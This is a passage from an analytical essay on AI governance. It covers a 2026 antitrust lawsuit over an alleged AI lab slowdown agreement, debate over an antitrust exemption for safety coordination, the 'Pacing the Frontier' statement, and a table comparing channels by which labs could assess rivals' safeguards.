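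Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower improvement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They say the law forbids the companies from agreeing with each other to slow down, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

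The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. If this argument succeeds, a lab that openly asks whether it may share safety information could create evidence against itself.

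Under Appendix A, Anthropic has publicly promised to match careful competitors if it has strong evidence about them. If a competitor published that evidence and Anthropic then slowed its own work to match, a plaintiff could call the promise and the evidence an offer and an acceptance. The argument looks weak where each company decides for itself, but it gives lawyers another reason to be cautious about publishing the evidence that the promise depends on.

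Politicians and regulators have mostly been hostile to an exemption. Huamani quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley telling a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), from the other side of politics, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

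Antitrust specialists are more divided. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' views on whether labs need special protection if they coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against competition, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and that the engineers' case may forbid it. A third suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle the coordination under existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implies.

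As Just Security points out, a statement by federal agencies about their own enforcement does not protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. Guidance would therefore leave the labs open to lawsuits like the one they have faced since September. Guidance was also not enough for cybersecurity. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress had to pass a law in December 2015.

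A similar bill for AI, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has sponsors from both parties. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address six kinds of security risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, limit other uses of what it learned, and notify the Department of Justice before a coordinated delay. The Just Security article is by supporters of the bill who helped develop the proposal behind it.

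These conditions would suit the problem of false alarms well. Labs could tell each other enough to correct a misreading, but a lab that used the information to justify dropping its own safeguards would struggle to show that it had acted only to reduce risk. The prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, but that was before the public dispute over the slowdown.

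### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to build

The idea of a joint slowdown had already gained wide support inside the labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July. It eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and hoped to build on existing work to monitor frontier releases.

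The signatories did not specify the tools. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered tentative proposals for American regulation. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed within a country or internationally. Tools for pacing would mainly show how fast a lab was advancing. A lab could keep to an agreed pace and still protect its models badly, so these tools would prevent labs from misjudging each other's safeguards only if governments designed them to check safeguards too.

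Even so, the statement may have made coordination easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. He would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

Axios objects to the cost, calling the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Some critics fear that regulation would mainly protect the companies asking for it. In Fortune (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself. According to the lawsuit, the July statement was an early stage of the alleged agreement. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, who signed the statement, warns that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

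International agreement looks difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls the proposal a "Cold War tactic", while many Americans worry that a slowdown would let China win. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Meserole's testimony gives this some support. He said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to 4 to 6 months. This is evidence that Chinese labs benefit from American progress, but it doesn't show that they would slow down equally if American labs did.

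### Which misreadings each channel could prevent

| Channel | What it could prevent | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Labs testing each other's released models | Some errors about a model's abilities and how often it refuses harmful requests | Misjudging hidden safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, or a model released since the tests |
| Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators | Misjudging hidden safeguards, if the evaluators may answer rivals' questions | Misjudging a lab that hosts no evaluators |
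| Government testing before release | Very little while the results stay secret; errors about abilities and safeguards if officials published their conclusions | Misjudging a lab that does not take part |
| Disclosure laws | Assuming that a lab assessed no risks because it published nothing | Misjudging how well safeguards work when the company has withheld the details |
| Frontier Model Forum | Misunderstandings among its six members about threats they all face | Misjudging SpaceXAI, smaller companies or Chinese labs, or a member that does not want to discuss its own release |

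Labs can partly fill the gap for Chinese developers by running their own tests on models with published weights. Closed models are harder to assess. Embedded evaluators are the only channel in the table that could meet all three tests for closed models, and only one company has promised to accept such evaluators.

Even with better information about a rival, labs with different thresholds could disagree about the same model, and a lab could misjudge how many attackers would switch to a rival's model. Correcting that misjudgment would require evidence about attackers, which no developer can supply by letting outsiders inspect it.
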